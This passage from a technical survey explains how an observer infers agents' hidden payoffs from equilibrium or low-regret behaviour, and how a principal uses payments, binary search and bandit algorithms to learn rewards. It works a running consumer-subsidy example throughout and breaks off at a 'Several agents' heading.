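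The observer may learn very little from the inequalities. At the crossroads with the traffic light, it sees one driver go and the other wait, each half of the time. This shows that, for either driver, driving is at least as good as waiting when the other waits, and waiting is at least as good as driving when the other drives. The true payoff of −10 for a collision fits these inequalities, but so do a payoff of −0.01 and a game in which every payoff is zero. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) notes that any behaviour is an equilibrium of a game with constant payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the all-zero solution by requiring each agent's payoff parameters to add up to 1, and they suggest choosing among the remaining solutions by a criterion such as having few non-zero entries. This gives a single answer, but the agents' behaviour is no more evidence for that answer than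 for the others.

The observer also has to know which agents influence each other, because working that out along with the payoffs makes the problem NP-hard.

Newer methods allow for imperfect data. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory*, estimate payoffs in general multiplayer games from mathematical conditions that hold at an equilibrium. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) say in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* that methods of this type are very sensitive to noise and can give degenerate estimates. They instead choose the payoffs that minimize the total the agents could have gained by each deviating alone. For any one outcome, this total equals Monderer and Tennenholtz's price of implementing it. In a simulated market with competing firms, their estimates stayed accurate when the observations were noisy and inconsistent with one another.

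Even this method treats behaviour as an equilibrium plus some error. Yorulmaz and Başar think this assumption is often untenable, because agents that are still adapting may be far from equilibrium and a game may have several equilibria.

### Payoffs that fit a given regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replace equilibrium with the assumption that the agent has low regret. They study advertisers who bid for space next to search results. An advertiser has a private value $v$ for each click. The observer knows the auction rules and everybody's bids, so it can calculate how many more clicks the advertiser would have received on average from some fixed bid $b'$, written $\Delta P(b')$, and how much more they would have cost, $\Delta C(b')$. If the advertiser's average regret is at most $\epsilon$, then for every $b'$

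$$v \cdot \Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \epsilon.$$

Fixed bids that would have won more clicks put an upper limit on $v$, and fixed bids that would have won fewer put a lower limit on it. The observer doesn't know $\epsilon$ either, so it collects all pairs $(v, \epsilon)$ of value and regret that satisfy every inequality.

The same calculation works for the consumer, whose two fixed choices are always buying dirty and always buying clean. Let $d$ be how much she prefers the dirty good before prices (the true value is 0.4), and let $R$ be her total regret. Suppose first that both goods always cost the same and she buys dirty in 90 of 100 weeks. Compared with always buying dirty, she lost $d$ in each of the other ten weeks, so $R \ge 10d$. Compared with always buying clean, she gained $d$ in each of the 90 weeks, so $R \ge -90d$.

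Now suppose that the dirty good costs 0.1 more than the clean one for 50 weeks and 0.5 more for the next 50, for reasons unrelated to the principal. The agent buys dirty in 45 of the first 50 weeks and 15 of the last 50. Compared with always buying clean, her purchases earned her $60d - 12$ more, and always buying dirty would have earned her $100d - 30$ more. The two conditions become $R \ge 12 - 60d$ and $R \ge 40d - 18$.

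| Total regret allowed over 100 weeks | Possible $d$, equal prices | Possible $d$, changing prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 4 | −0.04 to 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| 10 | −0.11 to 1.00 | 0.03 to 0.70 |

Allowing more regret widens the range of preferences that fit the agent's behavior. With equal prices, an observer who allows no regret wrongly concludes that she is indifferent. When prices change, her true preference of 0.4 fits even with zero regret, and the observer can be sure that she prefers the dirty good.

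*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, describes how an observer can get a single number by picking the value that implies the least regret. This doesn't work with only two actions, because the regret is always lowest where the two fixed choices are equally good, which is at the average price difference. Here the estimate is 0.3 whatever she bought. The method is more informative with many possible bids, because the chosen value is roughly the one whose best fixed bid would have won as many clicks as the advertiser actually won.

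Nekipelov and colleagues applied a version of this estimate to nine advertising accounts on the search engine Bing that changed their bids frequently. They measured regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. For about 30% of the ads in an account, the regret was zero or almost zero at some value. For the rest, the lowest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Advertisers typically bid about 60% of their estimated value. The advertisers' true values are unknown, so these data can't be used to check the estimates.

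Laboratory experiments can check estimates of players' values, because the experimenter assigns those values. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tries every value from 1 to 60 for each bidder and picks the one that implies the lowest regret. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, assume only that values with less regret are more likely. On experimental data from ad auctions and simple two-player games, their estimates were consistently more accurate than those based on minimum regret or Nash equilibrium. The consumer example suggests why, since her regret rises more slowly above 0.3 than below it. Giving more weight to values with less regret would therefore tend to push the estimate above 0.3, towards her true value of 0.4.

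### What early mistakes reveal

If an expert always buys the dirty good at equal prices, we learn that she prefers it, but not whether she prefers it by 0.01 or by 0.9. We can learn more about the size of the preference by watching a learner develop the same habit, because she takes longer to drop an option that is nearly as good.

Suppose a consumer sees the payoff each good would have given her every week and chooses using exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that Hartline describes. She picks each good with probability proportional to $(1+\eta)^{U}$, where $U$ is the total payoff it would have given her so far and $\eta$ is her learning rate. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and she prefers dirty to clean by 0.4 a week, the odds of dirty against clean start at one to one and grow by a factor of $1.1^{0.4} \approx 1.04$ every week. She buys clean about 18 times before she effectively stops.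 If she preferred dirty by only 0.2, she would buy clean about 37 times, because the odds would grow half as fast. An observer who knows $\eta$ can therefore estimate how strongly she prefers dirty from the number of clean purchases. Chance typically moves that number by four or five, and watching for longer barely improves the estimate because she rarely buys clean by then.

A UCB learner never stops exploring completely. With $\beta$ = 0.5 and payoffs of exactly 0.7 and 0.3, she buys clean 9 times in the first 1,000 weeks. She buys it the ninth time because its score, which includes a bonus for being little tried, has caught up with the dirty good's score. She does not buy it a tenth time because its score does not catch up again in those weeks. From these two facts, an observer can infer that the difference between the payoffs is between about 0.40 and 0.42. If the difference were 0.2,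 she would buy clean 30 times.

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study how to estimate an agent's rewards by watching it learn, which they call the inverse bandit problem. They prove that, for any learning algorithm, the less the agent explores, the less accurately an observer can estimate its rewards. For UCB-type learners, they give estimators that achieve the best possible trade-off between exploration and accuracy.

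Other researchers study agents whose actions also affect what happens next. Inferring rewards from behaviour in such settings is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it traditionally assumes that the agent is an expert. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, instead assume that the agent improves its strategy in steps, each time shifting probability towards actions that did better under its previous strategy. Two successive strategies are then enough, in principle, to recover the rewards up to changes that leave the best strategy the same. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-Based Learner*, assume that the agent adjusts the parameters of its strategy in whichever direction raises its reward fastest, so the observer can learn about the reward from the direction of each adjustment. In both cases the observer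 first has to estimate the strategies from the actions it sees.

An agent's mistakes can also reveal its payoffs if they follow a consistent pattern. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) study followers who choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. They prove that this bounded rationality makes the follower's payoffs more efficient to learn, because the frequency of each mistake depends on how much payoff the follower loses by making it.

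All these methods require knowing how the agent learns or errs. Not all recent work uses them. For example, *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) again looks for payoffs that make the observed actions consistent with an equilibrium.

### What no amount of watching settles

Zhang and colleagues point out that behaviour alone cannot distinguish strategically equivalent games, even though these games can differ in which outcome is best for the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, confessing is better by 1 whatever the other prisoner does. Suppose we add 4 to each prisoner's payoff whenever the other one confesses. Confessing is still better by 1, but each prisoner now gets 0 when both confess and −2 when both stay silent. The prisoners behave the same way in both games, but mutual confession is worse for them than mutual silence in the original game and better in the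 new one.

The agents' behaviour doesn't reveal which outcome they would like best. This is a problem for a principal that wants them to be as well off as possible, but not for one with its own target.

Watching an agent reveals little about how much it values actions it was never tempted to take. If the dirty good never costs more than 0.1 extra, a best-responding consumer always buys it, and the observer learns only that she prefers it by at least 0.1. A third good that she never buys could be worth slightly less to her than the others or nothing at all. The principal may need to know how much the agent values such an option, because the action the principal wants is often one that the agent never takes.

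The most general problem is that behaviour comes from an objective and a way of pursuing it, and the observer sees neither. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that the same behaviour always fits many combinations of objectives and ways of pursuing them. A consumer who always buys the dirty good may prefer it and choose well, prefer the clean good and reliably choose what she likes least, or have no preference and follow a fixed rule.

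A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange pairs or identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning a consumer who maximises one objective into one who minimises its opposite takes two minus signs, which hardly lengthens the program. A fixed rule with no objective needs only a description of the behaviour. No pair can be much shorter than that, because any pair that produces the behaviour also describes it. The true pair is probably longer, since it includes facts about the consumer's tastes and biases that never show in what she does.

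The ambiguity also affects ordinary learners. Consider two consumers who face equal prices. The first prefers the dirty good by 0.2 and learns at a rate of 0.21, while the second prefers it by 0.4 and learns at a rate of 0.1. Every week, the first is exactly as likely as the second to buy each good, because $1.21^{0.2} = 1.1^{0.4}$. An observer who knows that they use exponential weights, but not their learning rates, cannot tell them apart.

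Regulators who audit pricing algorithms can face the same difficulty. Hartline describes an audit that estimates a seller's costs as those that minimise its regret, then checks whether the remaining regret is low enough for competitive behaviour. In a simulation, the audit could miss algorithms that had settled on prices above the competitive level, because those prices would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs.

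### How a principal can narrow the possibilities

Assumptions about rationality exclude the strangest pairs of objective and learning rule. If the consumer in the table secretly preferred the clean good by 0.4, her total regret over the 100 weeks would be 36, so a principal confident that it is below 10 can reject that possibility. This confidence has to come from something other than the consumer's purchases, such as knowing what software an agent runs. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, also conclude that some form of rationality is necessary, because the behaviour of unmotivated agents in one game reveals little about what they would do in another. A regret bound may still leave a wide range of possible preferences. The consumers with preferences of 0.4 and 0.2 have expected total regrets of about 7 and 4, so a bound of 10 allows both.

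Variation in the environment can narrow the range further. Indifference fits the consumer's purchases perfectly when prices are equal, but when prices change it implies a total regret of 12, so the same bound of 10 excludes it. Kuleshov and Schrijvers combine observations from several games, such as drivers choosing routes on days when different roads are closed. Each game adds inequalities that the same payoffs must satisfy. Combining observations helps only if the agent's tastes stay the same. Nekipelov and colleagues suspect that some of their odd estimates come from advertisers whose values changed during the week.

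If the environment doesn't vary enough by itself, the principal can change it. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (2014) studies a seller who sets prices and sees what the consumer buys, instead of only observing prices that others set. A subsidy of 0.3 on the clean good would separate the two consumers who behave identically without it. The one who prefers dirty by 0.4 would keep moving towards dirty, while the one who prefers it by 0.2 would start moving towards clean. The principal can use payments to learn the payoff differences even without knowing the learning rule, though this takes more care than in this example.

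### Predicting actions without knowing the objective

A principal may not need to choose between two explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, it can use either one to forecast how many clean goods people will buy next month at current prices. Researchers also train machine-learning models to predict human play directly, as *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) notes.

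Waugh and colleagues predict behaviour in games without first deciding what the agents want. They assume that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel use, with unknown weights. They then require the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible set of weights. For the consumer who buys dirty 90% of the time at equal prices, the only prediction that qualifies is also 90%, because a lower share would increase her regret if she prefers dirty and a higher share would increase it if she prefers clean. In larger games many predictions usually qualify, and Waugh and colleagues pick the most random one, which has the smallest worst-case error among them on their measure.

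The method can also predict play in a new game with the same features, such as the one a subsidy creates. This assumes that weights which imply low regret in the old game also do so in the new one. If market prices have already varied by as much as the subsidy, the principal has seen how the agent responds to a comparable change. For a larger subsidy, the prediction depends on assumptions the principal couldn't check by watching.

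## How does the principal find the cheapest payment when rewards are hidden?

A principal that can pay can learn what the agent wants by making offers, rather than waiting to infer it from market prices. After each offer, it discards every set of rewards that would have produced a different response. Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes developed this approach, called policy teaching, in 2008 and 2009 for agents whose actions affect what happens next. Their principal has a limited budget, so it may be able to stop before it knows the rewards exactly. For example, if the government can afford a subsidy of at most 0.3 a week and the consumer turns down 0.3, the government knows after one offer that no affordable subsidy will work.

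Suppose first that the agent always takes the action with the highest reward plus payment, and that only the rewards are hidden.

### Searching for one payment

The government knows only that the consumer prefers the dirty good by somewhere between 0 and 1. It starts with a subsidy of 0.5 on the clean good. If she buys clean, the gap is at most 0.5, and if she buys dirty, it is at least 0.5. Either way, half of the range is gone, and the next offer goes in the middle of what remains. This is binary search, and seven offers locate the true gap of 0.4 to within 0.01:

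| Week | Subsidy | She buys | The gap lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | clean | 0 and 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | dirty | 0.250 and 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.375 | dirty | 0.375 and 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.438 | clean | 0.375 and 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.406 | clean | 0.375 and 0.406 |
| 6 | 0.391 | dirty | 0.391 and 0.406 |
| 7 | 0.398 | dirty | 0.398 and 0.406 |

Suppose a clean purchase is worth 1 to the government. If it had known the gap from the start, it would have kept almost 0.6 a week, or 4.2 over the seven weeks. With the search it keeps 1.66, which is 2.54 less. The four weeks in which she bought dirty account for 2.4 of that loss, and overpayments in the other three weeks account for 0.14. The government loses the whole benefit of a clean purchase when its offer is slightly too low, but only the excess when the offer is slightly too high.

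Searching is still better than settling for the first offer that works. A government that kept paying 0.5 would lose 0.1 every week, so a search recovers its extra cost about 20 weeks after it ends.

The principal should search more precisely when the game lasts longer. Over $T$ rounds, an error of $1/T$ in the payment costs at most 1 in total. Reaching that precision takes $\log_2 T$ offers, rounded up, which is 14 offers for 10,000 rounds and 20 for a million.

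### Several actions with unknown benefits

The government in this example knows what a clean purchase is worth to it. Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, study a principal that has to learn this too. The agent has $K$ actions and knows its reward $s_a$, between 0 and 1, from each action $a$. The principal gets a random reward with unknown mean $\theta_a$ when the agent takes action $a$. In each round, the principal offers a payment for one action and then sees which action the agent takes.

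By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, the smallest payment for action $a$ is $\pi^*_a = \max_{a'} s_{a'} - s_a$, so the most the principal can keep from that action is

$$\theta_a - \pi^*_a = \theta_a + s_a - \max_{a'} s_{a'}.$$

The last term is the same for every action, so the principal does best by aiming for the action with the highest combined reward, $\theta_a + s_a$.

The algorithm of Scheid and colleagues treats the two unknowns separately. It first runs a binary search of $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ rounds for each action to estimate the minimum payment that action requires, and adds $1/T$ to each estimate so that the agent is never indifferent. The principal can then get the agent to take any action by paying at most $2/T$ more than the minimum. Each action now yields the principal's random reward minus a known payment, which is an ordinary bandit problem that any standard bandit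 algorithm can solve.

The principal's regret is how much less it keeps than a principal that knew all the rewards and made the best offer in every round. If $D$ is the difference between the principal's highest and lowest mean reward, the proof gives

$$\text{regret} \le 2 + (1 + D)\,K\lceil \log_2 T \rceil + R_{\text{bandit}}.$$

The 2 comes from overpaying by up to $2/T$ in each of $T$ rounds. The middle term comes from the search, where each round adds at most 1 in payments and $D$ in lost rewards. $R_{\text{bandit}}$ is what the bandit algorithm loses while it learns the principal's own rewards. With UCB, it grows no faster than $\sqrt{KT \log T}$, and only as $\log T$ if the best action beats the others by a fixed margin. A principal that knew the minimum payments would still have this last term, so no method can do much better.

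Scheid and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem with five actions:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reward | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Principal's mean reward | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Minimum payment | 0.35 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| What the principal keeps | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.31 | 0.25 |

Without payments the agent takes action 2, which gives the principal 0.24 a round. Paying 0.26 for action 3 raises that to 0.62. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the search takes 70 rounds and adds at most 127 to the regret, while the main term of the bound for UCB is about 2,300. In simulations averaged over 100 runs, the algorithm's regret was nearly equal to that of UCB with the minimum payments known in advance.

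### When the options keep changing

Searching separately for each action doesn't help if the agent faces new options every week. Scheid and colleagues therefore extend the method to options described by $d$ features, such as a product's emissions and durability. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the principal doesn't know the weights. The principal's mean reward is another weighted sum of the same features. The principal now has to learn the agent's weights, which apply to every option.

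An offer on a single option no longer gives the principal clear information. If the agent accepts, the principal can't tell which option it would have taken otherwise, so it doesn't know what the payment outweighed. The principal instead offers large payments on two options at once, 3 on the first and $3 + \pi$ on the second. No option in this model ever needs a payment above 2, so the agent is certain to choose one of these two. Its choice shows whether it prefers the first option to the second by more than $\pi$, which rules out some of the possible weights.

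The principal can't choose freely which comparisons to make. The products on offer might differ only in emissions for months before any that differ in durability appear. The principal therefore searches only when its uncertainty about some pair of available options exceeds $1/T$, and otherwise runs a bandit algorithm. Halving the set of possible weights may also leave it just as wide in the direction that matters. Scheid and colleagues handle this with an existing search method that limits the number of search rounds to $192\,d \log(dT)$.

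Total regret then grows no faster than $d\sqrt{T}\log T$, which is close to the best possible even when the principal knows the agent's weights. But the constants are large. With five features, the limit on search rounds is about 10,400 in a game of 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee doesn't rule out searching for the whole game. In a game of a million rounds, the limit is about 14,800. Scheid and colleagues didn't run this version because the search requires finding the centre of a many-sided shape, which is hard to compute exactly. Approximations exist, but the researchers say implementing them would take significant work.

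### Random offers instead of a search

An earlier method, from Dogan, Shen and Aswani in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, doesn't search action by action. The principal occasionally puts random payments on all the actions at once and records which one the agent takes. If the agent takes action $i$ when the payments are $\pi_a$, its rewards must satisfy

$$s_i + \pi_i \ge s_a + \pi_a \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

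Each round adds inequalities of this kind, and the principal's estimate is any set of rewards that satisfies all of them. In the remaining rounds, the principal uses the estimate to work out which action would leave it with the most after payment. It then offers the estimated minimum payment for that action plus a safety margin.

Random offers become less informative as the number of actions grows. Dogan and colleagues show that if an estimate is off by $\beta$, a random offer exposes the error with probability at least $\alpha\beta^2$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the problem. In their formulas, each additional action cuts $\alpha$ by more than half. Binary search needs only $\log_2 T$ more rounds per additional action. In one of their simulations, a health provider pays a patient every week for 40 years to keep taking statins, with four levels of adherence. For a problem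 of that size, binary search would take 12 weeks per level, or 48 weeks in all.

Dogan and colleagues state a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$, but the published algorithm doesn't seem to achieve it. In round $t$, the algorithm makes a random offer with probability $m/t$, where $m$ is a constant of at least 4. With $m = 4$, that gives about 54 random offers in a million rounds. The safety margin shrinks only as random offers accumulate, so it is still above 0.5 after those million rounds. Paying that margin in every round would cost about 18 times the leading term of the bound.

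In the five-action experiment, Scheid and colleagues got the best results from this method with $m = 500$, or about 2,000 random offers in 10,000 rounds. With fewer random offers, its regret grew in proportion to time in some runs. Even with $m = 500$, it did worse than the search.

### Agents that make mistakes while learning

All of this assumes that the agent knows its own rewards. A consumer trying a new product usually doesn't, so she may turn down an offer she would have been better off accepting.

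Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, assume that such mistakes become rarer over time, with the probability of one in round $t$ being at most $k\sqrt{\log(2t)/t}$ for some constant $k$. With $k = 1$, the bound is 23% in round 100, 3% in round 10,000 and 0.4% in round one million. They prove that an epsilon-greedy agent that explores less over time satisfies this condition.

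A single mistake can leave no rewards that fit every choice, so the new estimator allows each inequality to fail by some amount and picks the rewards that minimize the total. Suppose the consumer accepts subsidies of 0.42 and 0.45, refuses 0.38, and refuses 0.6 by mistake. The total is then smallest, at 0.18, for any reward gap from 0.42 to 0.45. This estimate is a little too high, but more correct answers would gradually outweigh the mistake.

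For that to work, the principal has to make random offers more often than the agent makes mistakes. These offers are expensive, partly because the principal's costs here include payments offered on actions that the agent doesn't take. The resulting regret bound grows slightly faster than $T^{11/12}$. Average regret per round therefore falls roughly as $T^{-1/12}$, and halving it takes about 4,000 times as many rounds. The guarantee shows that the principal eventually learns, but it has little practical use.

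### Agents that go by their averages

Dogan and colleagues' agent chooses what is truly best for it, except when it makes mistakes. Liu and Ratliff drop that assumption as well in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*. Their agent takes the action with the highest sum of average reward so far and payment on offer.

Such an agent can do badly without help. Suppose one good gives a reward of 1 in 10% of purchases and another does so in 90%, with 0 otherwise, and the consumer starts by rating both at 0. If her first purchase of the worse good gives 1, its average will stay above 0 forever, so she never tries the better one. She isn't a no-regret learner, so the methods that come next, for agents with an arbitrary no-regret rule, don't apply to her.

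The search is difficult because the minimum payment changes while the principal is looking for it. Suppose the consumer has bought each good ten times, with an average reward of 0.7 from the dirty good and 0.3 from the other, and the government has narrowed its estimate of the gap to between 0.398 and 0.406. She then buys the dirty good again and gets a reward of 1. Its average rises to 0.727 and the gap to 0.427, which is outside the government's range. Ordinary binary search would never correct the range, because it only makes offers inside it, and she would refuse them all.

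Liu and Ratliff add a check. Whenever the agent refuses an offer, the principal repeats the last payment that it accepted. If the agent refuses that too, the minimum payment has risen above the range. The principal stops searching and adds a margin to that payment. The checks at most double the length of the search, to $2\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ rounds. The final payment is always enough at that moment, and it exceeds the minimum by at most

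$$\frac{4}{T} + \frac{\lceil \log_2 T \rceil}{N_a} + \frac{2}{\min_i N_i},$$

where $N_i$ is how often the agent has taken action $i$ and $a$ is the action that the principal wants. These terms reflect how far an average can still move. After 1,000 dirty purchases instead of ten, the lucky one would have raised the gap by only 0.0003.

The last term depends on the action that the agent has tried least. Standard algorithms of this type divide the game into phases of growing length and permanently drop any action that looks bad, which would be a mistake here. The government soon stops aiming for the dirty good, but the subsidy it needs still depends on how the consumer rates that good, and a single purchase can change her rating a lot if she has bought it only a few times. In each phase, the principal therefore pays the agent to take the dropped actions a moderate number of times, roughly in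 proportion to the square root of the phase's length. The government would sometimes subsidise the dirty good in order to spend less on the clean one.

The principal also has to decide which actions to drop. It wants to compare combined rewards but can't see the agent's averages, so it builds its own averages into the payments. For each remaining action, it offers 1 plus the average reward it has itself received from that action, with a small extra amount for the action it is testing. The agent adds its own average to each payment and picks the action with the highest total. If the agent passes over the tested action despite the extra amount, some other action has a clearly higher combined reward, and the principal drops the tested one.

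The resulting regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log(KT)}$ in long games. By this measure, the principal does hardly worse with an agent that is still forming its averages than with one that knows its rewards. However, Liu and Ratliff measure regret against a principal that knows the agent's current averages, so the benchmark changes as the agent learns. Their principal also can't match the $\log T$ rate that the simpler search achieves when one action is clearly best, because it has to keep returning to bad actions.

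### Agents that sometimes explore

Random choices harm a binary search more than drifting averages do, because the search never returns to a half it has discarded. If the consumer happens to buy dirty when the government offers 0.5, the government concludes that the gap is above 0.5. She then accepts all its later offers and the search ends just above 0.5, so the government overpays by at least 0.1 a week from then on. If she instead happens to buy clean at 0.25, the search ends near 0.25, and she refuses that subsidy whenever she isn't exploring.

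Liu and Ratliff consider agents that explore in any way, as long as the probability of exploring falls at the rate that Dogan and colleagues assume for mistakes. To find the payment despite this exploration, the principal repeats each search, running about 26 searches of up to 28 rounds for each action in each phase of a 10,000-round game. Even if the agent explores in 3% of rounds, a 28-round search has about a 40% chance of containing no exploration, so at least one of the 26 almost certainly has none.

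The principal doesn't know which candidate payment is sound, so it sorts them from lowest to highest and tries them in turn, counting how often the agent takes a different action from the one being paid for. When that count exceeds what the agent's exploration could explain, the principal moves on to the next payment. The sound payment would pass this test, so the principal never has to go beyond it, and any payment it settles on earlier is cheaper. The principal also repeats the test it uses to decide whether to drop an action, and follows the majority of the agent's responses.

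This protection requires the principal to use larger safety margins and to pay the agent to take bad actions about $T^{2/3}$ times instead of $\sqrt{T}$ times. Regret therefore grows as $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the agent knows its true rewards and only explores occasionally, a simpler version of the method reduces the rate to $\sqrt{T}$, far below the $T^{11/12}$ rate of Dogan and colleagues for the same kind of agent.

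Liu and Ratliff also study options described by features when the agent estimates its weights from experience and doesn't explore. These estimates fluctuate, so a single answer could lead the principal to rule out the agent's true weights. The principal therefore discards less of the set of possible weights after each answer. The regret again grows as $T^{2/3}$.

### How the guarantees compare

The last column of this table shows the average regret per round after a million rounds implied by the power of $T$, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions or features.

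| Work | The agent goes by | Explores or errs | Regret grows at most as | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogan and colleagues, first paper | true rewards | no | $\sqrt{T\log T}$, as stated | 0.001 |
| Scheid and colleagues | true rewards | no | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ | 0.001 |
| Liu and Ratliff | averages so far | no | $\sqrt{KT\log(KT)}$ | 0.001 |
| Dogan and colleagues, second paper | true rewards | yes | just over $T^{11/12}$ | 0.32 |
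| Liu and Ratliff | true rewards | yes | $\sqrt{KT}\log^2(KT)$ | 0.001 |
| Liu and Ratliff | averages so far | yes | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}\log^{2/3}T$ | 0.01 |
| Scheid and colleagues, features | true rewards | no | $d\sqrt{T}\log T$ | 0.001 |
| Liu and Ratliff, features | estimated weights | no | $d^{4/3}T^{2/3}\log^{2/3}(KT)$ | 0.01 |

The logarithms aren't negligible. After a million rounds, $\log^2 T$ is about 190, which would turn an average of 0.001 into 0.19.

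For agents that choose by average reward and explore, nobody has shown that regret must grow as $T^{2/3}$. The best known lower bound is $\sqrt{KT}$, the same as for an ordinary bandit problem, and Liu and Ratliff leave open whether the gap can be closed. They also leave open what happens when exploration fades more slowly than they assume. The principal has to know an upper limit on how often the agent explores, and that limit has to shrink towards zero. The epsilon-greedy consumer from the first section doesn't meet this condition, because she never stops picking at random one week in ten.

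All these methods also assume that the agent is myopic. Scheid and colleagues point out that this is reasonable if each agent deals with the principal only once. But in their model, successive agents must then have the same rewards. If one consumer has a gap of 0.2 and the next has a gap of 0.6, their answers don't narrow down either gap.

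## Can payments reveal the payoffs when the learning rule is unknown?

The searches described so far rely on agents whose answers depend on the current offer, or on averages that change slowly. If the principal knows only that an agent has low regret, it can't assume either. Regret adds up gains and losses over the whole game, so an agent that did well in the past can respond badly to new offers for a long time and still have low regret.

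Suppose the government pays the consumer 1 for each clean purchase for 100 weeks, then pays nothing for another 100. She buys clean while she is paid and dirty afterwards, which earns her 130 + 70 = 200. Always buying clean would have earned her 160 and always buying dirty 140, so her regret is −40. The government then starts a binary search with an offer of 0.5. Clean now earns her 0.1 more per week than dirty, but she can buy dirty for 400 weeks before her regret reaches zero. The government would wrongly conclude that the gap is above 0.5 and never offer less.

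Testing each offer for longer doesn't solve the problem. If an offer is within 0.01 of the true gap, the same lead of 40 lasts 4,000 weeks, and she can build up new leads during the longer tests.

### Payments that cancel the payoffs

Zhang and colleagues choose payments under which the agent can't build up much of a lead. For an agent with $m$ actions, the principal always offers payments between 0 and 2 that sum to $m$. The consumer has two actions, so her payments add up to 2, and both start at 1. Since only payoff differences affect her behaviour, we can measure her payoffs $u(a)$ from their average of 0.5, which makes dirty worth 0.2 and clean −0.2.

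The principal now plays a zero-sum game against the agent, in which the agent tries to maximize the sum of payoff and payment and the principal tries to minimize it. The principal's best choice is $p(a) = 1 - u(a)$, or 0.8 for the dirty good and 1.2 for the clean one. Both goods then give the consumer a total of 1. With any other split, one good would be worth more than 1 and she would buy that one. The equilibrium payments differ by 0.4, which is the gap the government wants to know.

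The key lemma covers play that is only close to equilibrium. If neither side could gain more than $g$ by switching, then

$$\sum_a |u(a) + p(a) - 1| \le 4mg.$$

The proof is by contradiction. The principal could hold the agent to exactly 1 with the cancelling payments, so the agent's total is at most $1 + g$. Suppose the sum were larger than $4mg$. The terms $u(a) + p(a) - 1$ add up to zero, because the payoffs add up to zero and the payments to $m$. The positive terms alone must then add up to more than $2mg$. There are at most $m$ of them, so at least one is larger than $2g$. The corresponding action would give the agent more than $1 + 2g$, so the agent could gain more than $g$ by switching to it, which contradicts the assumption.

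The principal can't compute the cancelling payments directly because it doesn't know $u$. But it can approach them in small steps, since the effect of a change in payments depends only on how often the agent takes each action. If the consumer buys dirty with probability 0.7, lowering the payment for dirty by 0.01 costs her 0.007 on average, whatever her payoffs are. After each round, the principal lowers each payment in proportion to the probability $x_t(a)$ with which the agent took that action:

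$$p_{t+1} = \Pi\left(p_t - \eta x_t\right), \qquad \eta = \sqrt{m/T}.$$

Here $\Pi$ picks the nearest payments that satisfy the limits. At the end, the principal averages the payments over all rounds and estimates $u(a)$ as $1 - \bar p(a)$. If the principal sees only actions, it can use the action taken in place of the probabilities.

In a game of 10,000 weeks, $\eta$ is 0.014, so each dirty purchase lowers the payment for dirty by 0.007 and raises the payment for clean by the same amount. A consumer who always takes the better deal buys dirty for 29 weeks, until the payments are about 0.795 for dirty and 1.205 for clean, and then alternates between the goods. Over the whole game, the payments average 0.80 and 1.20.

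Another learning rule would produce a different path but nearly the same averages. If the agent's regret is at most $R(T)$, no fixed action would have earned it more than $R(T)$ above what it got. The principal's own rule is also a no-regret algorithm, with regret of at most $\sqrt{mT}$. The agent therefore got at most $\sqrt{mT}$ more than the total of $T$ it would have got under constant cancelling payments. Together, these two facts give

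$$u(a) + \bar p(a) \le 1 + \frac{\sqrt{mT} + R(T)}{T} \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

With two goods, one is above 1 by as much as the other is below it, so this limits the error in both directions. If $R(T) = \sqrt{T}$, each average payment is within 0.024 of its correct value after 10,000 weeks. The estimated gap is within 0.05 of its correct value by then, and within 0.005 after a million weeks. In general, if regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, the principal can learn the payoffs to within $\varepsilon$, up to strategic equivalence, in a number of rounds proportional to $(m^3 + C^2m^2)/\varepsilon^2$.

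The same reasoning shows why the consumer can't earn much more than she would have by buying the same good every week. The two goods' values average 1 every week, so at least one of them would have earned her 10,000 or more if she had bought it for all 10,000 weeks. She can have earned at most 141 more than that. If the government had kept switching between subsidies of 1 and 0, that difference could have grown by 0.2 a week, to 2,000.

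This protection is expensive because the government pays about 1 a week throughout and, by this bound, may need 233,000 weeks to locate the gap to within 0.01. Seven offers were enough when the consumer always best-responded.

### Several agents

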